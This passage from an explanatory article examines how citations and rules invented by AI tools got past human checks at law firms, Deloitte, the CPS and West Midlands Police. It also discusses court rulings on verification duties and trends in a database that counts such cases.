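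The account came into question in November, when the Sunday Times reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford after Cooke's findings. He had left his post by the time the Committee reported in February. The police watchdog opened an investigation into officers' conduct, and the government began reviewing its guidance for safety groups.

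### Whom people trusted

| Organisation | Control on paper | Who relied on another person's work | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Internal review | The government department | An academic found it |
| Pinsent Masons | Fact-checking by the user and a supervisor | Two senior lawyers | The judge looked up the rule |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Training, AI policy, citation review | – | Opposing lawyers found it |
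| CPS | Duty to verify cases | A junior barrister | It came to light before the hearing |
| West Midlands Police | Intelligence structure | Police leaders and the safety group | Press, MPs and inspectors asked questions |

In four of the five cases, people passed on or acted on material they had received from another person, not directly from an AI. The senior lawyers at Pinsent Masons trusted a colleague, the Australian department trusted Deloitte, and the safety group trusted the police. The lawyers and police leaders didn't know AI was involved, so a certificate on the AI tool could not have made them more or less careful.

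Other court cases fit the same pattern. BIICL, a legal research institute, describes an English case in which a client and his solicitor relied on 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The client had done the research using AI and other online sources, and the solicitor had not verified it. In Delaware, a court found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Lack of time seems a better explanation for his failure to check than trust in AI.

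Trusting a colleague used to be safer because a lawyer could hardly quote the exact words of a rule without having read it. An AI can now write convincing legal text in seconds whether or not the rule exists, so a supervisor who still treats a quotation as proof of research will be wrong more often.

In a 2025 English ruling that Mullen quotes, the senior judge Victoria Sharp extended the duty to check, holding that lawyers must verify AI research even when someone else did it. She also told the profession's leaders to take "practical and effective measures". Mullen added that supervisors should make sure junior lawyers disclose whether they used AI and whether they checked the results. Disclosure would at least have given the senior lawyers at Pinsent Masons a reason to look up the rule.

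### Why rules to check failed

Deloitte, Sullivan & Cromwell and the CPS all explained their errors by saying that people had not followed the proper process. This may be true, but it also protects the process from criticism, because if a policy tells staff to check everything, any error that gets out is by definition a breach of the policy. An organization can find out whether its policy works only by testing it, for example with planted errors.

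Most of the people who found the errors had their own source of information and no stake in the output. The judge and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons both had reason to doubt that the court had an express power to release a liquidator. The judge looked up the rule, but the senior associate, whose client wanted the release, accepted that her colleague had found the rule.

Mullen pointed out that nobody was opposing the application, so no other side could notice a mistake. Most business decisions also have no opposing side. If the broadband company's assistant invents a reason why a customer is likely to leave, no opposing lawyer will check it.

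Several organisations have since added or proposed rules, but many of these restate the duty to verify. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule makes it easier to punish people who don't check, but it may not lead more people to check, since the lawyers at Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell already had that duty.

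### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is a poor guide to how often law firms make such mistakes.

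The number of cases Charlotin recorded fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, but recent decisions may take time to reach the database. Charlotin largely credits better AI models for the decline and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

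The count fell by 19% from the first quarter to the third. If the number of filings prepared with AI grew by 20% over that period, and courts noticed the same share of invented material, the rate per AI-prepared filing fell by about a third. But courts may be noticing a smaller share if AI errors are shifting from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which are harder to spot.

Counts also depend on what each one includes. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, and calls the full number of fake citations "necessarily wider". Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 UK cases by October, including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI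 problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

These figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the filings in which a lawyer used AI and got everything right. Leaving out those successes makes reliance on AI look more dangerous than it is, though undetected errors have the opposite effect. Courts are also unusually good at exposing errors, since judges and opposing lawyers have the skill and a reason to look for them. That may partly explain why so many of the known cases are legal ones.
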